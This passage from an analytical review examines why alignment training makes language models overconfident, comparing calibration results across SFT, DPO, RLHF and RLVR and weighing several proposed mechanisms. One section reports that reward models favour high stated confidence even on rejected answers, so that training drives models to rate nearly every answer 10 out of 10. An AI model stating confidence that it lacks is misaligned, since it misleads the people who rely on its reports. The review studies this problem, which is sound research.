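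The loss of accuracy is doubtful. When Huang and colleagues report PopQA and TriviaQA separately, alignment raises accuracy by 9 to 15 points for every model listed. The pooled and separate results cannot come from the same runs. Pooling two question sets in the same bins can never give an ECE above the weighted average of their separate ECEs, but Mistral 7B's base ECE is 0.097 in the pooled results and 0.045 and 0.036 in the separate ones. ECE still rises after alignment in both sets of results. In the separate results, it is between 0.02 and 0.05 for the base models and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the aligned ones.

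Matching answers as text could also distort the measured calibration error, because it marks a correct answer as wrong if its form is unexpected. Two annotators checked 500 answers with at least 95% confidence that the program had marked wrong, and they agreed with the program on 493. Bad grading therefore explains few of the confident errors. But ECE also depends on answers below 95% confidence, which the annotators did not check.

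Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.17 for the same assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, on TriviaQA, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.34. Tan and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers and put five worked examples in the prompt, and one of these differences probably explains why their assistant looks less overconfident. Their averaging method cannot explain it, because they took the ordinary average of the token probabilities, which is never lower than the geometric mean.

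Tan and colleagues also compared base and aligned models with accuracy held fixed. They gave each base model the answers its aligned version had written and used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.03 with the base model's probabilities and 0.17 with the aligned model's for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.03 and 0.21 for OLMo 2 7B, and 0.11 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Because the answers and correctness verdicts were identical, the difference comes entirely from the probabilities. On the harder Natural Questions, the base models' probabilities were still better calibrated than the aligned models', but their calibration was poor, with ECEs of 0.23 to 0.32.

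### How much of the increase comes from the chat format?

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of training and the chat format by giving three aligned models a prompt without chat markers. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, but did not report ECE for this test.

| Model | Base | Aligned, bare prompt | Aligned, chat format | Share of the increase that remains with the bare prompt |
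|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights explain most of the overconfidence, because confident errors remain 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The last column does not support "most", because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B.

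The test also changed more than the chat markers. The base models' prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to give only the name, and the bare prompt for the aligned models had neither. Without them, an assistant may write a longer answer, and a few less predictable words can pull its mean probability below 95%. The bare prompt may therefore lead the test to understate the overconfidence that comes from the weights. The result shows that training multiplies confident errors even without the chat format, but not how much of the increase comes from each. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' estimate that training accounts for more than 80% of the increase is better evidence, because they gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt, though the estimate applies to multiple-choice questions.

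### A task where alignment made no consistent difference

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models on sorting short requests by purpose. They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, which the models had to label with one of 60 intents, such as "alarm query". The models wrote the label freely, and the product of its token probabilities served as the confidence. Eight base models had an aligned counterpart:

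| Model | ECE, base | ECE, aligned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 15.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 68.8% | 64.2% |
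| Mistral 7B | 0.171 | 0.249 | 65.0% | 62.2% |

ECE rose for five models and fell for three, and the average rose only from 0.209 to 0.211. With 500 requests, noise could explain a small change such as Llama 3.2 1B's, but not the falls of more than 0.10 for the two larger Qwen models. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not generally worsen calibration.

These base models were much worse calibrated than those in the other studies, and at least one was probably underconfident. Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.8% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.312, but its ECE was 0.396. Its confidence was most likely too low in most cases, averaging about 0.29. Multiplying token probabilities makes such low confidence more likely. If a base model is underconfident, training that raises its confidence can improve its calibration.

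Llama 3.1 8B appears in three of the studies, which give opposite verdicts on the same two sets of weights:

| Study | Task | Confidence | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Exam questions with options | Letter probabilities | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual questions | Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Labelling requests | Product of token probabilities | 0.396 | 0.329 |

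Meta trained the model only once, so the disagreement must come from the task, prompt or confidence method, not the training recipe. All three results are still compatible with alignment making the model more confident. On the labelling task, if the aligned version was consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident, its mean confidence was either about 0.97 or about 0.31, both above the base model's estimated 0.29. No similar conclusion is possible for the two Qwen models that improved, because the direction of their errors is unknown.

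Good calibration on one task is also weak evidence of good calibration on others. The aligned version of Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.066 on the labelling task, the lowest of the reasonably accurate models, but Tan and colleagues measured 0.26 for the same version on MMLU, 0.34 on TriviaQA and 0.56 on Natural Questions.

### SFT or preference training?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained the models themselves, so they could vary one stage at a time. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B for three passes on either Alpaca, an instruction set that an OpenAI model had generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca version. At each point, they measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, naming entities in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions.

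SFT generally raised ECE, and more passes usually raised it further. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration the most. After one pass on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had become better at following the question format. Its ECE then rose quickly in later passes. RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration further on any of the three tasks, even after three passes.

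This suggests that SFT is the stage that harms calibration, but the RLHF stage was unusually light. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for it, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA kept the increase in ECE from pass to pass very small, often around 0.001, so it may partly explain why RLHF did no harm. The starting point may also matter, because full fine-tuning on Alpaca had already damaged calibration more than any other recipe they tried.

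Later studies tested public checkpoints saved after each training stage and found further deterioration after SFT. Tan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, and Huang and colleagues tested two series of models on their factual questions. The table below includes first-token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. Lower entropy means the probability is more concentrated, whether or not the answer is right.

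| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, ECE from token probabilities | | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ECE from stated confidence | | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 training, confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Same, first-token entropy | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| Mistral 7B with Zephyr training, confident errors | 186 | 13 | 655 | |
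| Same, first-token entropy | 3.15 | 1.98 | 0.70 | |

For OLMo 2, most of the final ECE from token probabilities was already present after SFT. It was 0.163 at that stage, then DPO added 0.033 and RLVR added 0.016, bringing it to 0.212. Tan and colleagues' reliability diagrams show the base model closer to the diagonal than any of the three later versions. However, the calibration of stated confidence improved at each stage after SFT, so a developer who checked only stated confidence would conclude that preference training helped.

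The Tülu 3 series has the most complete record, and its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. Confident errors rose at every stage, with the largest increase, 363, after DPO. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, so part of the increase in confident errors reflects more answers passing the 95% threshold. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from about 4% to 13%.

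The stage that looks worst in the Tülu 3 series depends on the measure used. SFT accounts for 48% of the fall in first-token entropy and DPO for 40%, but DPO accounts for 46% of the increase in confident errors and SFT for only 25%. The fixed 95% threshold for confident errors may miss much of SFT's effect, because it excludes answers whose confidence rises from 60% to 90%.

In the Mistral series, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, mostly because the answers got longer. The base model's answers averaged about three tokens and the SFT version's roughly ten to twelve, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the mean probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, the SFT version had 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. First-token entropy, which does not depend on answer length, fell by similar amounts at the two stages.

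Huang and colleagues also continued DPO on an already aligned Mistral 7B, using 3,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. ECE was 0.282 after one pass and 0.410 after ten, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The lost accuracy explains only about 0.05 of the 0.13 increase in ECE, so prolonged preference training can damage calibration by itself. Huang and colleagues call the ten passes a stress test. ECE was only 0.301 after two passes, so a typical training run may do much less damage.

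The evidence suggests that SFT worsens calibration in most recipes and that DPO worsens it further, at least when confidence is read from token probabilities. It does not show that each stage contributes a fixed share of the harm. Zhu and colleagues' RLHF used a different algorithm from DPO and changed far fewer weights. None of these experiments applied preference training to a base model without SFT first, so the harm from DPO may depend on what SFT had already done to the model.

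## Why would preference training make a model overconfident?

Three mechanisms, alone or together, could explain the rise in calibration error after preference training. RLHF can turn a slight preference for one response into near-certainty. Reward models can give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. The DPO loss keeps falling as the model favours the preferred response more strongly, however wide the gap already is.

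### From a slight preference to near-certainty

RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If 60% of people prefer $y_1$, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

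The language model's probabilities, written $\pi$, then change to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible solution is

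$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from this distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical.

For any two responses, training therefore multiplies their starting odds by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. If both start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first, then $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 1.5 and the model picks it 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model picks it 98% of the time. The result also depends on the starting probability:

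| Starting probability of the response that 60% prefer | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 98.9% |

With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the response with the highest reward, even if people favour it only 51% to 49%.

Preference training can damage calibration because it sharpens the model's probabilities toward the answers raters prefer, and those preferences are not probabilities of being right. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers on many questions, assigns its first choice 60% probability, and is right 60% of the time. If the raters have no better information than the model and favour its first choice 60 to 40, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises its confidence to 98.9%. The model is still right 60% of the time, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.39. If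 the raters can check the answers, the difference in reward is evidence about which answer is right, and some of the extra confidence is justified. If the reward model scores both answers equally, their odds don't change.

Real training usually stops before reaching the solution these figures describe. But a $\beta$ of 0.1 is not extreme. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started the RLHF runs in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with smaller penalties of 0.01 and 0.05.

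### Preference collapse and multiple-choice answers

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to describe the effect of a lopsided starting model. In the first row of the table, a response that most people prefer ends up with a probability of 1.5% even with $\beta = 1$, because it started at 1%. The reward makes less difference as the starting probability approaches 0 or 1. This happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and it is separate from the sharpening that a small $\beta$ causes.

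They looked for lopsided starting probabilities in two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated the share of the pair's total probability assigned to the first. The starting models' shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' were more evenly spread. After ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 1$, the average KL divergence between the trained model's shares and the reward model's was 2.23 for Llama 2 and 1.16 for OPT.

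If a model only exaggerated the reward model's preferences, the divergence would be at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69. These averages are higher, so the trained models must often have given more probability to the response with the lower reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that response length is the cause, because a response's probability shrinks with every token, so two responses of different lengths can have very different probabilities.

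In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions. Training on a preferred and a rejected response pushes the model's relative probability for the preferred one above the share of people who chose it. They expect the same effect on pairs the model has never seen, including pairs of the option letters A to D. The model would then put nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

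Their evidence for this is indirect. They show that finished models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions, which any of the three mechanisms could cause. They do not measure whether the models exaggerate human preferences, or whether those that exaggerate more are also more overconfident. The 2024 experiments measure preferences but not calibration. The suspected role of length can't apply to option letters, which are normally one token each, but sharpening from a small $\beta$ could still affect them.

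Temperature scaling partly tests whether training sharpened the model's probabilities uniformly. If the starting model was calibrated and training multiplied all its log-odds by the same factor, dividing the raw scores by that factor would restore calibration completely. In the 2025 paper, temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on the main test set for the four aligned models. Uniform sharpening may therefore explain some of the calibration error, but it does not explain a good deal of it. This result is compatible with the RLHF solution, because reward gaps differ from question to question and need not follow the model's original confidence.

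### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

A reward model can also encourage overconfidence directly. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a made-up rating to each response, using random whole numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

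In the main comparison, the reward model scored the same response twice, once with a high confidence rating and once with a low one. The researchers also attached low ratings to the preferred responses and high ratings to the rejected ones, to test whether confidence could outweigh quality. The table covers two ordinary reward models and one DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because the DPO loss defines a score for every response. The percentages exclude the few ties.

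| How often the model gave the higher score to | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tülu 2 DPO 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, same preferred response | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence, same rejected response | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Rejected response, no ratings attached | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Rejected response with high confidence, against preferred response with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

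It is reasonable for a reward model to favour high confidence on a good response, but both ordinary reward models also almost always favour it on responses that people had rejected (second row). This bias was strong enough to change which response ArmoRM chose. It picked the rejected response in 8% of pairs without confidence ratings and in 59% when that response had the higher rating. The DPO model had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

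Rejected responses are not always wrong. One is a sensible account of how to clean a car, which someone presumably found less helpful than the alternative. The test therefore shows that reward models favour high confidence regardless of a response's quality, which is slightly different from favouring it regardless of truth. The test does not identify the source of this bias. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data seldom include confidence ratings, so the bias may come from a more general preference for assertive language.

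Under the RLHF solution, even a small reward bonus for high confidence ratings could have a large effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, a constant advantage of 0.405 would multiply the odds of a high rating by 58. To test whether models become more confident, Leng and colleagues first compared two public models with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence ratings, while the later ones gave mostly high ratings.

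They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They tested each model on six question sets, both with direct answers and with reasoning first, for 24 comparisons in total. The paper reports that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT alone, but in its results table, PPO raised ECE in 11 comparisons and lowered it in 13.

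Ordinary PPO tests this mechanism only weakly, because its prompts did not include a request for confidence ratings and the reward model seldom had any to score. A second version of the training added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with direct answers. Mean confidence in the table is accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

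| Test | ECE after SFT | ECE after PPO | ECE after PPO with ratings | Mean confidence, SFT | PPO | PPO with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
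| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Ordinary PPO seems to have raised confidence slightly, but it raised accuracy more on four of the six tests, so ECE fell. PPO with ratings pushed confidence almost to the maximum on every test. On the maths and counting questions, AUROC was exactly 0.5, so the model very probably rated every answer 10 out of 10. Its ratings there no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

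The effect was weaker for Mistral 7B, where adding the ratings raised ECE in only 6 of 12 comparisons, against 9 of 12 for Llama, possibly because Mistral's training used a lower learning rate and a larger penalty for drifting. The clearest evidence that the reward model causes the overconfidence is that, with the same kind of prompts, ECE was lower in all 24 comparisons when the reward model was retrained to favour low confidence on rejected responses.

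This mechanism concerns stated confidence, and Leng and colleagues did not test whether token probabilities also changed. Nor does it operate in every training recipe. When Tan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B, the ECE of stated confidence fell after DPO while the ECE of token probabilities rose, which is hard to explain by a bias towards high ratings.

### A loss with no stopping point

For each pair, DPO compares how much more likely the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ have become since the start of training:

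$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The loss for the pair is $-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap $\Delta$ always lowers the loss. This is the core of Huang and colleagues' explanation for confident errors.

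The slope never reaches zero, but it becomes very small. With $\beta = 0.1$, its size is 0.05 when $\Delta = 0$, 0.027 when $\Delta = 10$ and 0.0007 when $\Delta = 50$. The gap can in principle grow without limit, but its growth slows sharply once it is wide.

For the gap to have no limit, each pair must also have one fixed label. If the same pair appeared many times and people chose $y_w$ in 60% of cases, the average loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta = \ln 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a gap of 4.05, the same as in the RLHF solution. But preference data typically contain one verdict per pair, so the observed preference is 100% and no finite gap minimizes the loss. The SFT loss on a single example also has a slope that never reaches zero, but ordinary text continues in different ways after similar openings, which keeps the model from pushing the probability of any one continuation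 toward 1.

Huang and colleagues present a proof that DPO drives the model towards certainty on facts it does not know. The proof shows that widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs always lowers the loss. It does not establish that confidence must rise on other questions, which has to be tested experimentally. The gap can also widen when the rejected response becomes less likely, and a long response can spread the change over hundreds of tokens.

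Their main measure is the first-token margin, the difference between the model's two highest raw scores (logits) for the first token of its answer. A margin of $M$ makes the top token $e^M$ times as likely as the runner-up. They trained the aligned Mistral 7B with DPO for one pass at each of three values of $\beta$ and tested it on the same factual questions as before.

| | First-token margin | Confident errors (95% or more) | ECE | Accuracy |
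|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this DPO run | 3.61 | 1,615 | 0.357 | 47.8% |
| β = 0.20 | 3.79 | 1,595 | 0.370 | 47.4% |
| β = 0.10 | 3.90 | 1,630 | 0.377 | 47.2% |
| β = 0.05 | 4.07 | 1,701 | 0.389 | 46.8% |

Margins and ECE rose in every run, most with the smallest $\beta$. This is consistent with an unlimited gap, but also with the RLHF solution, in which a smaller $\beta$ produces sharper preferences. After ten passes with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reached 4.51, making the top token about 91 times as likely as the runner-up, up from 37 times at the start.

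Huang and colleagues tested for cause more directly by capping the gap that the loss rewards. After eight passes, the cap reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559, but after one pass it removed only 39 of 1,630. Unlimited growth in the gap therefore seems to matter in prolonged training and much less in a short run, at least for a model that was already overconfident at the start.

Other results complicate the explanation. Qwen3 8B's margin was about 2.2, with no runaway growth, even though the model started with its probability spread widely over possible first tokens, the condition under which the proof predicts such growth. When the researchers trained Mistral on a different preference set, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the margins on the training pairs were much smaller, but the model made 1,718 confident errors on the factual questions, compared with 1,630 before the change of dataset. Its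 ECE was lower, at 0.362 against 0.377.

In the public Tülu 3 checkpoints, the first-token margin rises at every stage, from 1.26 in the base model to 1.47 after SFT, 1.78 after DPO and 2.02 after RLVR. DPO adds the most, but RLVR adds nearly as much without the DPO loss, so training without that loss can also widen the margin.

### Where margins open inside the network

Huang and colleagues also looked for the layers where this overconfidence appears. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B, and converts only the last layer's output into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers' outputs to estimate which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

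They applied it to 500 confident right answers and 500 confident wrong ones from the Mistral assistant, and to 500 confident right answers and all 97 confident wrong ones from the base model. The margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26. It then grew to more than 4 within about three layers, so nearly all of the growth came in roughly the last 15% of the network.

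The final token also settled late. The table gives the average layer from which the eventual first token stayed on top:

| Model | Layers | Base, wrong | Base, right | Aligned, wrong | Aligned, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

This analysis shows where a confident answer forms, but it cannot show that alignment caused the confidence. Every answer analyzed had at least 95% confidence at the end, so a wide margin had to appear at some layer. It appeared in late layers for both right and wrong answers, in both the base and the aligned model. Alignment greatly increased the number of confident errors, but confident errors developed across the layers in much the same way in both models.

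The near-zero margins in earlier layers are also hard to interpret because the logit lens applies the final conversion to internal states that later layers have yet to process. A small margin may mean only that the lens can't detect an answer the model already has. In a separate test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state at layer 16. The classifiers partly distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 for the base model and 0.77 after ten passes of DPO. Some information about correctness is therefore present long before the margins widen, and DPO did not remove it.

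According to the paper's appendix, the aligned model's probabilities at layer 16 are far more concentrated than the base model's, but the main text describes the probabilities at that layer as widely spread in every group. If the appendix is right, alignment changes the model well before the last few layers. Comparing both models on the same questions, regardless of their final confidence, would help settle this, as would replacing the aligned model's last layers with the base model's and checking whether its confidence falls.

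### Where the largest gap should lie

MCE depends on the worst level of confidence, and the three mechanisms make somewhat different predictions about where that is. For sharpening, take a calibrated model that chooses between two answers, and suppose training multiplies its log-odds by a constant without changing which answer it picks. Its accuracy at a new confidence $c$ is then its old confidence, so the gap is easy to calculate:

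| Log-odds multiplied by | Largest gap | Confidence where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Calibration error is largest when the model's confidence is high but below certainty, and this peak moves to higher confidence as the sharpening gets stronger. With more than two possible answers, the peak can occur at lower confidence, because sharpening can raise the leading answer's probability from 20% to 60% when every other answer is less likely.

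If a reward model favours high confidence ratings, training against it should produce the largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy at the top of the rating scale. If a model rates every answer 10 out of 10, only one bin is occupied, and both MCE and ECE equal its error rate. Llama 3 8B after PPO with ratings fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 50.3% and an ECE of 0.497 on the counting questions. The gap may not appear in the same model's token probabilities.

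If margins can grow without limit, token-probability confidence should also move towards 1 as training continues, and the largest calibration gap should shift to higher confidence levels with it. Sharpening under a fixed $\beta$ should instead level off once the model reaches the RLHF solution. It is therefore easier to tell the two apart by tracking the gap over many passes through the training data than by checking where it lies in a finished model.

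A rough check using Huang and colleagues' counts shows that the largest gap between confidence and accuracy is not in the highest confidence band. When the aligned Llama 3.1 8B had at least 95% confidence, it was right 89% of the time, a gap of at most 0.11. Its ECE over all answers was 0.262, so its answers below 95% confidence must have had an average gap of at least 0.31. The same calculation gives at least 0.31 for Mistral Nemo 12B and between 0.42 and 0.47 for the other three aligned models, in each case well above the largest possible gap in the top band.

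This pattern fits partial sharpening better than margins that grew until the models were nearly certain, since only 24% to 40% of the aligned models' answers reached 95% confidence. Margins on the deciding token could still be very wide, because these confidences are averaged over all the tokens in an answer. For token probabilities, checking only the most confident answers would have missed the largest calibration gap in all five models.

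## What do chat formats, instruction data and right-or-wrong rewards add?

Preference training cannot be the only cause of miscalibration, because calibration error often rises after SFT, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 models, confident errors also kept increasing during RLVR. Confidence also depends on what a model learns from the training examples besides the answer, on who appears to have given the answer in a chat, and on how guesses are rewarded.

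### Learning a format along with an answer

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in a model's reply. Answer uncertainty concerns which option is right. Format uncertainty concerns how to begin, for instance with an option letter or with "Let's think step by step". If $F$ is the format that begins with a letter, the probability of a reply $y$ in that format to a question $x$ is

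$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Suppose a base model begins its answer with an answer letter only 30% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those cases. The probability of B as the next token is then 0.21. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, using 0.21 as its confidence makes it look badly underconfident. Normalizing over the answer letters would recover the 0.70.

He and colleagues found this pattern in Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the models put little probability on the answer letters and looked underconfident. With five worked examples, they nearly always began with a letter and their confidence was well calibrated. The examples had settled the format and left uncertainty about the answer roughly unchanged. The aligned versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, tended to begin with a letter even without examples and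 were overconfident in both cases.

An SFT example contains both a format and an answer, and the loss pushes up the probability of every token in it. To separate their effects, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with replies of the form "(A)". They computed the loss only on the opening parenthesis in one version, only on the letter in another, and on both in a third. They then tested all three on MMLU without examples in the prompt. After training on the parenthesis alone, accuracy, ECE and mean confidence were close to those of the base model given five examples. Training on the letter, with or without the parenthesis, made the model overconfident.

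The three versions shared the same data and starting weights, so the difference must be due to the choice of tokens. But the result comes from one model and one narrow task, and free text has no obvious counterpart to the parenthesis. Training on either token also changed the probability of the other, so the two were not fully separated.

He and colleagues attribute the overconfidence that comes from learning the letters to SFT data, which give each question a single answer, in effect a probability of 100%, and so push the model towards certainty. That is true for examples the model can memorize. On new questions of the same kind, certainty would raise the SFT loss, which is lowest when confidence matches accuracy. A change of task may therefore matter more. A model that has become justifiably confident about duplicate questions could carry that confidence over to exam questions it finds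 much harder.

Results from *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* fit this explanation. The paper fine-tuned three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 labelled examples of either everyday-knowledge questions or content moderation, then tested them on the same task and a similar one. SFT on the labels lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons, from 0.18 to 0.06 on average. However, these models were very overconfident to begin with, and the training also taught them to answer without reasoning first, which may account for part of the improvement.

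### An answer from the model or from the user

A chat format marks each message as coming from the user or from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects a model's confidence. They placed each option of an MMLU question in turn in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The table shows the results averaged over the six open models they tested.

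| Method | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | ECE, base model | ECE, aligned, own answer | ECE, aligned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points. It also appeared on questions without options, including maths word problems, where the average difference was 10 to 20 points depending on the method.

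Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats an answer as reliable because the answer appears to be its own. That inference would be reasonable in a real chat, since a model's chosen answer is right more often than a random option. It wasn't reasonable in the main test, because the researchers had put all four options into the assistant's message and the model would have chosen at most one of them. A sycophantic model would instead be more confident in the user's answer.

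Along with the label, the prompts for the percentage and the verbal scale changed slightly. They used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore propose asking for the confidence in a separate prompt, with both the question and the model's answer in the user's message. This requires no retraining or access to the weights. As the table shows, it removed about half of the gap in ECE between aligned and base models for P(True) and about four fifths for percentages. On the verbal scale, the aligned models were then better calibrated than the base models.

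Part of this improvement comes from lower confidence alone. Three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence across the board would have reduced the error. Qwen3 4B was an exception. Its P(True) fell by 16 points on average, but its ECE hardly moved, from 0.214 to 0.212, so the change must have added about as much underconfidence as it removed overconfidence. Giving every option a confidence of 25% would produce a Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better. With the fix, the six models beat that on average only on the verbal scale, with 0.181, compared with 0.208 for P(True) and 0.352 for percentages.

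The ownership effect also explains little of the harm that training does to calibration. Without chat markers, the aligned models' average ECE was still 0.27, 0.55 and 0.45 for the three methods, not far below the values for their own answers in a chat. Reframing the answer is better understood as a correction for overconfidence that mostly exists even without the chat format.

### Calibration over meanings

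To measure a model's confidence in free-text answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is scored as correct if that group's answer is correct.

Pretraining does not explicitly optimize the calibration of the probability that a model's answer will have a given meaning, so it is surprising that this probability is calibrated at all. The usual argument is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. But in this case the adjustment has to cover every phrasing of an answer, and the model can only make it one token at a time, starting with the first. Something inside the model must therefore indicate how likely it is to end up with each meaning before it writes anything.

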